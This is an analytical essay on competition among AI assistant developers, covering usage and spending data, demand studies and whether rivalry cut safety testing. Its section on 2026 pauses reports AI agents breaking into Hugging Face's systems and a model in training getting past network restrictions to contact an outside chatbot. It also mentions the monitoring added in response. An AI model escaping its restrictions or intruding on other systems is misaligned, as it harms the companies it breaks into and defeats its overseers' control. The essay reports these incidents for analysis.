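Apptopia estimated in its May brief that 40.3 per cent of American phone users had never used a chatbot app as of April, down from 42.3 per cent in December. It also estimated that 9 or 10 per cent of these people try one each month, which would have cut the share to about 28 per cent by April, so one of the estimates is probably wrong. Retention seems to be weakest among casual users, half of whom stop using the apps in any given month.

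A saturated American app market is weak evidence about the rest of the world. The marketing agency Graphite, using Similarweb data, found that visits to the largest assistants had risen by 37 per cent in a year to more than 76 billion a month, and that only 8.8 per cent of those visits came from the United States. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that visits to ChatGPT hardly grew for seven months and then rose by almost 20 per cent to a record 61.35 billion in September.

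### People who use more than one assistant

Apptopia's July brief found that 86 per cent of American users used one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11 per cent used two and 3 per cent used three or more. That is less multi-homing than the 20 per cent from the end of 2025, but the July figures count an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month, while the earlier figure counted a single use. The difference therefore doesn't mean that people gave up their second app.

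Apptopia's staff have interpreted multi-homing, the use of more than one assistant, in opposite ways. In February, a vice-president compared the market to video streaming, in which several companies can prosper because viewers subscribe to more than one. In July, the company argued that most people need only one assistant, because the products are very similar and rivals quickly copy each other's improvements.

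The July explanation fits casual users better. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week has no reason to learn two products, so developers compete to be that person's only assistant. Heavy users have more reason to find out which product is best at each task.

Kantrowitz treats the growth in multi-homing (using more than one assistant) as evidence that the race is not zero-sum. That is right for user counts, but a second assistant could still take time from the first. Apptopia checked this by measuring how long people spent in an app on days they used it, in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival.

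After downloading Claude, ChatGPT users spent about 4 minutes a day less in ChatGPT, a fall of 13.5 per cent. They spent 26 minutes a day in Claude on the days they used it, so most of that time didn't come from ChatGPT. In the other three cases (Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, and Grok users who downloaded either), people spent more time in their original app afterwards.

These results probably understate how much time a rival takes from the first assistant. People may download a second assistant because they have just started a job or project that needs more AI, and their use of the first might have risen even more if they hadn't downloaded the second. Apptopia didn't compare them with similar people who didn't download a second assistant.

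The same problem affects newer data on Muse, Meta's assistant. According to HeadTopics' *Apptopiaデータ分析：Claude利用者でMuse併用率高く、相乗効果確認*, 27 per cent of American Claude users had also used Muse in the previous 30 days, compared with 16 per cent of ChatGPT users. After 45 days, 68 per cent of the Claude users who had tried Muse were still using Claude, compared with 54 per cent of those who hadn't. HeadTopics wrongly names Anthropic as Muse's developer, so its figures need some caution. Even if they are correct, trying Muse may not have kept anyone with Claude, because keen users are more likely both to try a new assistant and to keep the one they have.

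### Time and spending

The total time people spend with AI has grown faster than the number of users. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, more than double the 17.2 billion of a year earlier. People spent 5.3 trillion hours on all mobile apps in 2025, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*. The 36 billion hours projected for AI apps are only about 1.4 per cent of half that total. People spent another 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026, up 41 per cent from a year earlier.

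ChatGPT has a larger share of time than of users. If the monthly averages Huang reports apply to all the users Sensor Tower counted, ChatGPT had 55 per cent of the three assistants' users in May 2026 but 71 per cent of their time. Graphite found that ChatGPT received 81.4 per cent of visits to the six largest assistants from July to September, while Claude received 6.8 per cent and Gemini 5 per cent.

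Rivals have been gaining time too. Between June and December 2025, time per user fell by 6.4 per cent at ChatGPT and rose by 283 per cent at Claude, according to Apptopia's January brief. The most active tenth of Claude's users went from 39 minutes a day to 186, while ChatGPT's went from 148 to 139. Americans who open Claude on a given day often spend longer in it than ChatGPT's users do in ChatGPT, but its lower monthly average suggests that many people open it on fewer days.

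The time Americans spend on chatbot apps may also be growing more slowly. Chatbot apps' share of Americans' mobile app time fell by about 8 per cent from April to May 2026, the biggest monthly drop in a year, but was still about twice as high as a year earlier.

Spending through app stores went from $1.83 billion in the first half of 2025 to a projected $4.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to ABP Live's *Claude, Gemini And Grok Are Eating Into ChatGPT's Lead*. Spending per hour of app use was about 11 or 12 cents in both periods, so total spending rose roughly in line with use. Claude's monthly mobile revenue per American user rose much faster, from less than $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026.

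However, only 4.5 per cent of American consumers had a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026, and the top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of all consumer spending on AI. These figures come from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in Asianet Newsable's *a16z report*. On average, a customer in the top tenth spent about nine times as much as one outside it. Developers could expand the market by persuading the other 95 per cent of consumers to pay, but for now they have a strong reason to compete for the few who already spend a lot.

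### What three new models did to demand

Economists can measure business stealing more directly by watching what happens to existing products when a new one arrives. The preliminary paper *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) does this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where more than a million users can reach hundreds of AI models through one connection. Software developers there can switch models with little effort.

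Fradkin collected daily usage data from 11 January to 11 April 2025 for 249 models, all created in 2024 or later. Total use rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day, and daily revenue rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Average revenue per million tokens therefore fell from about $1.70 to about $0.80.

He then looked at three releases and at rival models that might have lost users to them:

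- Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly fell, but use of rivals such as DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o didn't obviously change. Anthropic mostly took customers from itself.
- Google fully released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, on 5 February. It soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost use at the same time. He reads this as market expansion.
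- Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. Use rose quickly, again without an obvious fall elsewhere. But the first version was free and Google limited how much people could use it, so it says less about demand at normal prices.

In all three cases, use jumped at release and settled within a few weeks, although use of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing after that, but more slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach the top of many standard tests, so a developer without an established lead could win customers quickly. At least on OpenRouter, a good model could still gain users after arriving a month late.

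However, customers didn't all move to the best-scoring or cheapest model. On a coding test that Fradkin cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, scored 60.4. Claude also cost more, at $3 per million input tokens to Gemini's $1.25. People still used Claude more, perhaps because programmers liked something that tests don't measure, trusted the brand, or used software designed to work with Claude. Google's limits on the free version probably also reduced Gemini's use.

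Fradkin also found that apps use a mix of models. The coding apps Cline and Roo Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most and Gemini 2.5 Pro second most, but also made substantial use of DeepSeek and others. SillyTavern, an app for chatting with invented characters, mostly used DeepSeek and Claude, while Shapes Inc, a similar app, mostly used cheap, fast models. He concludes that the models are differentiated, since otherwise one model would dominate at each price.

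But an app may use several models even if each of its users uses only one. For example, 600 users might always choose Claude while the other 400 always choose Gemini. Fradkin's data don't follow individual users, so they are better evidence that models are differentiated than that individual people use several models.

The evidence for market expansion is also weaker than it looks, because OpenRouter was growing so fast. If its growth was steady, total use rose by about 28 per cent every two weeks. A rival whose use stayed flat for two weeks would have ended up more than a fifth lower than if it had grown as fast as the marketplace. The new model could have taken some of that missing use.

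Fradkin acknowledges that a release may also draw people to OpenRouter who had been buying models elsewhere, which would expand OpenRouter but not the whole market. The data exclude ChatGPT and other developers' own apps, and an unusually large share of the usage is programming and character chat. The data cover only three months in early 2025, when the market was much smaller.

### Whether arriving early keeps users

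ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and still has the most users, but its lead has shrunk. Its share of the combined users of ChatGPT and Gemini, with people who use both counted twice, fell from 78 per cent in December 2024 to 66 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in May 2026. Choi and colleagues' model of early release depends on a similar number, *k*, which is the share an early entrant keeps against an equal rival. ChatGPT's share does not directly estimate *k*, because the products have never been equal and Google can promote Gemini to people who already use its other services.

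Still, a lead that shrinks is worth much less than a permanent one. ChatGPT's lead over an even split with Gemini fell by about 40 per cent in 2025, from 28 to 16 percentage points. Suppose an early release earns a developer an extra $1 billion in profit in the first year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the advantage is worth $11 billion if it lasts for ever, but only $2.2 billion if it shrinks by 40 per cent a year. A developer that assumes its early users will stay for good could therefore accept five times as much risk as it should to get them.

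Switching costs may explain why ChatGPT keeps so many of its users. Suppose someone would need three hours to teach a new assistant the preferences their old one has stored, and values an hour at $20. If the new assistant is better by $5 a month, switching pays off only after a year. But the user can avoid this cost by keeping both assistants and moving tasks across one at a time. Stored preferences would then slow a rival's growth without preventing it, which is consistent with Claude quadrupling its users while ChatGPT kept growing.

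According to Apptopia, about 68 per cent of the most frequent users of chatbot apps are still in that group the following month, and almost none of the rest stop using AI altogether. These figures show strong loyalty to AI apps in general, but they don't measure loyalty to one assistant or show whether people stay because of stored memory, habit or simply liking the product.

New assistants can also become better at keeping users. Apptopia's March brief reports that Claude's churn rate had fallen by 20 percentage points in seven months. But later data from the research company YipitData, cited in Andreessen Horowitz's report, showed that fewer people were starting subscriptions to Claude and more were cancelling them, while desktop use fell in July and August. ChatGPT recovered after OpenAI released new models in July. People who moved to Claude in the spring had apparently not switched permanently.

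Default placement also lets some companies gain users without being first. Google has built Gemini into Android, its search engine, Gmail and Google Docs. In India, where Android runs on more than 90 per cent of smartphones, Gemini had 31.6 per cent of the market in May 2026, compared with 27.7 per cent across all 25 countries. That difference is small, but Android is common in most other countries too, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of Gemini's share comes from Android. Google also moved existing paying customers onto its AI plan, which raised Gemini's subscriber count without those customers having to choose Gemini over a rival.

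Promoting a chatbot through popular products doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Microsoft can promote Copilot to hundreds of millions of Windows and Office users, yet the consumer app lost 84 per cent of its daily American users between March and July 2026, before Microsoft merged it with the version for businesses. Meta AI, which Meta can promote through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, overtook Gemini to become the second-largest chatbot app in the United States, with 17.7 per cent of daily users to Gemini's 17.2. But in July its users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, compared with about 22 for ChatGPT users.

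User data could also protect a leader. A developer with more users sees more of its model's mistakes and can win still more users by fixing them, as in the simulations in *The Perils of Exploration under Competition*.

This advantage shrinks if the developer learns less from each extra conversation than from the one before. Suppose a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of conversations it learns from. A leader with four times as much data as its rival then makes half as many errors. Users would probably notice the difference between error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, but they might not notice the difference between 0.5 and 1 per cent. Data about one person's preferences improves the product only for that person, so it can make existing users reluctant to leave but does little to attract new ones.

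Claude's growth is evidence against a strong advantage from general user data. In December 2025 it had about one-seventeenth as many users as ChatGPT, yet over the next five months it gained three times as many users as ChatGPT did. But many people chose Claude for coding, and its popularity with programmers may have given Anthropic plenty of data on that task, so data could still protect leaders in particular fields.

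The lead in capability seems to change hands faster than the lead in users. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out only a month after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and beat it on the coding test. Fradkin argues that developers release better models so often that none can expect to always have the best one.

ChatGPT has kept the largest audience, but its rivals have risen and fallen quickly. In the United States, Grok's share of daily users rose from 1.6 per cent in January 2025 to 15.2 per cent a year later, then fell to 8.7 per cent in June 2026. Part of that fall is due to Apptopia adding Meta AI to its count, but Grok also lost 28 per cent of its daily users between April and June. Being second or third has so far given a developer little protection, and we can't tell from one company's lead whether it stayed first because it was early, was well known or had a good product.

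### Where one developer's gain is another's loss

Competition for daily app users in the United States has been close to zero-sum since early 2026. If a developer delays a release there, rivals will probably gain much of the usage it loses. But across Sensor Tower's 25 countries, the three largest assistants all gained users over the same months, so a model that assumes a fixed pool of users would overstate how many a developer loses by delaying. That model may become more accurate in other countries as downloads slow.

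Assistants still take up too little of people's day to compete much for their time overall, but they may already compete within particular activities. A student writing an essay with Claude is probably not also writing it with ChatGPT, even if people spend more time on both apps over the year.

Advertising budgets are closer to fixed, at least within a year. If a shop has $10,000 for online advertising and spends $1,000 of it on ChatGPT ads, some other company usually loses that $1,000. The money is more likely to come from Google Search or Instagram than from another assistant, because most assistants sell little or no advertising. Google and Meta therefore have more to lose than Anthropic when ChatGPT's advertising grows.

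Developers also buy advertising, which is much like buying tickets in Tullock's lottery. According to Huang, American spending on advertising for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 was more than three times the figure a year earlier, with OpenAI's spending up by over 800 per cent and Anthropic's by 1,184 per cent. Some of these advertisements bring in people who have never used AI. In a country where the number of daily users has stopped growing, more of the spending probably goes on winning users from other assistants or keeping existing ones.

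When a customer signs an exclusive contract with one developer, the others get nothing from that customer until the contract ends. Such contracts also make release dates more important. If two developers take turns having the best model, a company that can switch every month may buy from both over the year, while one that signs a year-long exclusive contract gives all its business to whichever is ahead when it signs. Companies that build their software to work with several models, as Cline and Roo Code did, avoid being tied to one developer, which gives developers less reason to hurry.

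Computing power is scarce in the short run because chipmakers and data-centre builders need time to increase supply. If one developer rents a group of chips this quarter, others can't use them and may have to choose between training a new model, testing it and serving customers. Over several years, high demand encourages suppliers to build more, so one developer's purchases don't necessarily leave less for the others.

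The same scarcity of computing power can limit how many users developers take from each other. Fradkin points out that limited capacity may stop any one provider from capturing the market. If 100 customers want to leave a developer that has delayed its new model, but its rival has enough computing power to serve only 40 of them, the other 60 have to stay or wait. Until the rival gets more chips, the developer therefore loses fewer customers than a comparison of the two models would suggest.

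## Have developers cut safety effort under competitive pressure?

A developer that expects to lose customers by testing for longer has a reason to test less. Showing that competition led a particular developer to cut safety effort requires evidence that a rival made a move, that the developer then released earlier or spent less on safety than planned, and that nothing else explains the change better. Few public cases meet all these conditions. Developers rarely reveal planned release dates, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a rival's launch changed them.

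Testing time is also an imperfect measure of safety effort. Suppose a developer used to release two models a year and test each for 12 weeks, and now releases six a year and tests each for 4 weeks. It still does 24 weeks of testing a year, but each model gets a third as much. Four weeks may be enough if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and automated tests have replaced slow manual ones, but not if each model brings new dangers that take testers months to find.

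The public record probably makes developers look more careful than they are. Companies announce their own pauses, but news of shortened tests comes mostly from unnamed employees, who may exaggerate.

### Shorter tests and a "code red" at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. One tester of GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

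The Decoder noted these reports when OpenAI revised its main safety policy a few days later. The new policy, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gave a technical reason for changing how OpenAI tested its models. The company said advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it was releasing them more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. It planned to check the automated results with occasional deeper studies.

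Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can quickly measure a danger that researchers already understand, but people looking for unfamiliar dangers still need time. OpenAI also chose how often to release models, and competition may have influenced that choice. The reports are good evidence that testers had less time, but they don't link any particular cut to a rival's move.

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a widely reported "code red" memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, and said it had been working on the model for many months.

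The memo shows that OpenAI responded to a rival, but not that it tested GPT-5.2 less. OpenAI reportedly postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants, so at least some of the extra effort came from other products. We would need OpenAI's testing schedule from before Gemini 3 came out to know whether any also came from safety work.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

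The full text is stricter than the summary that critics quoted. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release, judge that loosening its own rules wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. If every developer followed the same clause, they could all loosen their safeguards towards the level of the least careful developer, but not below it.

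The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent, and a rival's careless release raises it to 5 per cent. If OpenAI then loosened its safeguards, the chance might rise only to 5.2 per cent, because most attackers would already be using the rival's model. OpenAI could accurately call that increase small. But if the rival later fixed its model, attackers could switch to OpenAI's, and the chance might fall only to 4 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, OpenAI would have to tighten its safeguards again.

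Rivals' releases can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose how much this affected their judgment.

OpenAI also decides what its strictest rules require. Its 2025 framework has a "Critical" level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a model at that level, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*,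 OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The document described the safeguards OpenAI would use and still linked to the 2025 framework.

OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule, because it did specify safeguards. But it specified them when a valuable model was nearly ready for release. Commercial pressure could have influenced what it specified without anyone breaking a rule, although there is no public evidence that it did.

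Anthropic is the clearest case of competition changing a safety commitment. In February 2026, it adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also gave other reasons, including that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

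Anthropic itself cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for the change. But what it changed was a promise, which a developer can weaken without doing less safety work. We don't know whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy.

The new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is close. If two developers would each pause only with a lead of at least three months, and they are one month apart, neither will pause, even if both would gladly do so together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a prize race, the leader cuts safety most when the runner-up is close behind, which suggests that a close race is a bad time to rule out a pause.

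### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI interrupted training twice in the second half of 2026. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability.

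On 20 September, another model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that OpenAI resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

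OpenAI's new monitoring may reduce its output more than the September pause did. The pause lasted 11 days, or 3 per cent of a year. Constantin estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, computing power that used to be enough for 120 tasks would be enough for only 100, which is like losing two months a year. The actual loss is probably smaller, because some work needs less monitoring.

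OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause in training, because OpenAI gave up revenue it could have earned soon. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra business a better model would have brought in.

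The restrictions continued into the autumn. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. It now wanted stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training and a safety review before each new stage of use.

Other developers also slowed some of their work. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, paused training in its riskier simulated environments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was also suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to manage alone.

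Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

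By Gan's figure of 8.3 per cent a month, a racing lab would accept a six-week delay only if the delay reduced the cumulative danger by more than 11 per cent. Anthropic may believe that its delay will achieve that reduction. It may also face weaker competition than Gan assumed, or lose less than six weeks of progress, since its staff can keep improving existing models and use the spare computing power for other work.

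The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year that included six weeks without progress would still bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as a full year at the old rate.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company listed on the stock market. Other news could have moved the price, and some investors may have expected new regulation to hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that shareholders always punish a company for slowing down.

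### Calls to slow down together

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei presented his November essay as the second part of a September essay that had called for slower AI development. He now proposed laws that would require independent tests and block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. He still opposed stopping development, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

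A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had acted without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

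A company in a collective action problem would talk this way, but a company that has already paid for expensive safeguards also gains if the law makes its rivals pay for them too. A better test of sincerity is whether a developer supports rules that would make it stop while leaving its rivals free to catch up.

OpenAI's proposal would be hard to enforce as it stands. It would base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs can't easily compare their scores and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because OpenAI calculates them with internal code. Without a measurement they all trust, developers can't watch each other's progress as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

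### Incidents, liability and regulators

OpenAI's own security failures explain the timing of its two pauses better than its rivals' actions do. Both pauses followed such failures, and OpenAI resumed training after adding safeguards. KTVU lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that became public between July and September 2026. The break-ins by Google's models happened in May, and Google disclosed them only after a newspaper asked.

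Competition may still have contributed to the incidents. Meta blamed a configuration error during a test, and OpenAI's September failure also involved a configuration error. A hurried team might make more such errors, but so might any team that gives a much more capable model tasks designed for weaker ones. No public evidence shows that the errors became more common after a rival's launch. A company could check by comparing its error logs with competitors' release dates.

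Liability gave the companies another reason to slow down. A developer can blame the criminal who uses its model in an attack, but if the developer's own test breaks into another company, the victim knows to sue the developer. The break-ins therefore made the developer bear some of the harm that usually falls on outsiders. Liability is a strong reason for caution when someone can trace the harm, but a much weaker one when the quality of testing slowly declines.

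Developers also face new laws. OpenAI published a governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices met California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own published safety framework. Anthropic, with annualized revenue of about $33 billion, takes in that much in about 16 minutes. The European Union was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic.

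These causes are hard to separate because they occurred together. Anthropic's November delay seems the least connected to a single incident or law, although it followed months of both. If the incidents stop and developers keep their slower schedules while rivals catch up, the case that their restraint is voluntary will be much stronger.

### People in a model race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online to play a version of Han's race game in pairs. Each player took the role of a company and repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know which round would be the last. The winner got a prize worth 100, which the players shared if they tied.

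Unsafe choices put a player at risk of losing everything, but only if the player won or tied. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who was unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who was unsafe in half the rounds.

Domingos and Han expected participants to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also measured participants' general willingness to take risks, which didn't predict their choices in the game. Across all groups, 56 per cent of choices in the first five rounds were unsafe.

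The game's rules may partly explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses the safe option, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk.

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

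*Expected earnings over nine rounds against a player who is always safe, calculated from the rules of the experiment*

So even at 90 per cent, a player could gain a lot by accepting a little danger, if the other player didn't respond. A small lead is rarely worth this much to a real AI developer, because rivals who are slightly behind still have customers.

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. If a player in a level race had a 50 per cent chance of making an unsafe choice after both players made safe ones, they estimate that the chance would be about 65 per cent had the opponent's last choice been unsafe instead.

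The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step ahead reduced a player's chance of choosing unsafely, for example from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimate was that being further ahead slightly increased the chance of another unsafe choice.

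Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without one. An unsafe choice could wipe out only the player's own earnings, while many of the worst AI risks fall on outsiders. The tendency to copy an opponent seems the most likely finding to apply to companies, since developers follow each other's launches closely. But companies also have lawyers, boards and reputations, which the players didn't have.

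### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, a 2026 study whose authors include Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Each model played both sides of 30 races. The table shows six of the models beside the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
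| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it played differently. An opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but only a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 was much more consistent than people, making the unsafe choice almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

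A short description of the company's executive could change the results more than the rules did. In the models given this test, describing the executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. A researcher could therefore get almost any answer about AI races by choosing the description.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't give this check to the seven models in the comparison, and stronger models would probably do better.

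Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The payments and instructions changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition. The study is mainly useful as a warning against using language models to predict what companies will do.

### What competition does to quality elsewhere

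Other fields provide better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can measure quality and compare people who face different amounts of competition. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein did this for structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and often compete to publish first. A public database records objective measures of each structure's quality.

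Hill and Stein found that the proteins that looked most promising in advance attracted more competing teams, who finished faster and produced worse structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first, which suggests that the race itself lowered quality, rather than any greater difficulty in studying promising proteins.

AI developers have a similar reason to rush their most valuable projects, and outsiders also find it hard to judge the quality of their work at first. In another study of the same field, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race still got a substantial share of the credit, and that scientists overestimated the penalty for losing. Developers might likewise rush because they overestimate the penalty for coming second. Unlike a poor protein structure, which other scientists can redo, an attack carried out with an unsafe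 model can't be undone.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 inspection sites in New York State. Customers with polluting cars benefit from lower standards, but the pollution affects everyone else. Sites with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

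The same could happen with AI assistants that refuse fewer dangerous requests, since the user gets the answer and strangers bear the risk. But New York limited what sites could charge, which left them fewer legal ways to compete. AI developers can also attract customers with lower prices or better products, so they may depend less on leniency.

Competition can also improve quality, though two studies of English hospitals suggest this depends on the conditions. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) examined the 1990s, when hospitals competed for contracts partly on price and buyers knew little about how well patients did. Hospitals facing more competition reduced waiting times, which buyers could see, but more of their heart attack patients died. After reforms in 2006, patients could choose their hospital and the government fixed prices. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that death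 rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

The market for AI looks more like the hospitals of the 1990s, because buyers can compare prices and speed far more easily than safety.

Independent inspectors could make safety easier to compare. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would begin examining its models and safeguards from inside the company. It set rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

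An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that inspectors' honesty depends partly on who chooses and pays them. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. OpenAI can decide whether to invite its assessors back, which gives them some reason to be lenient even if they take no money from the company.
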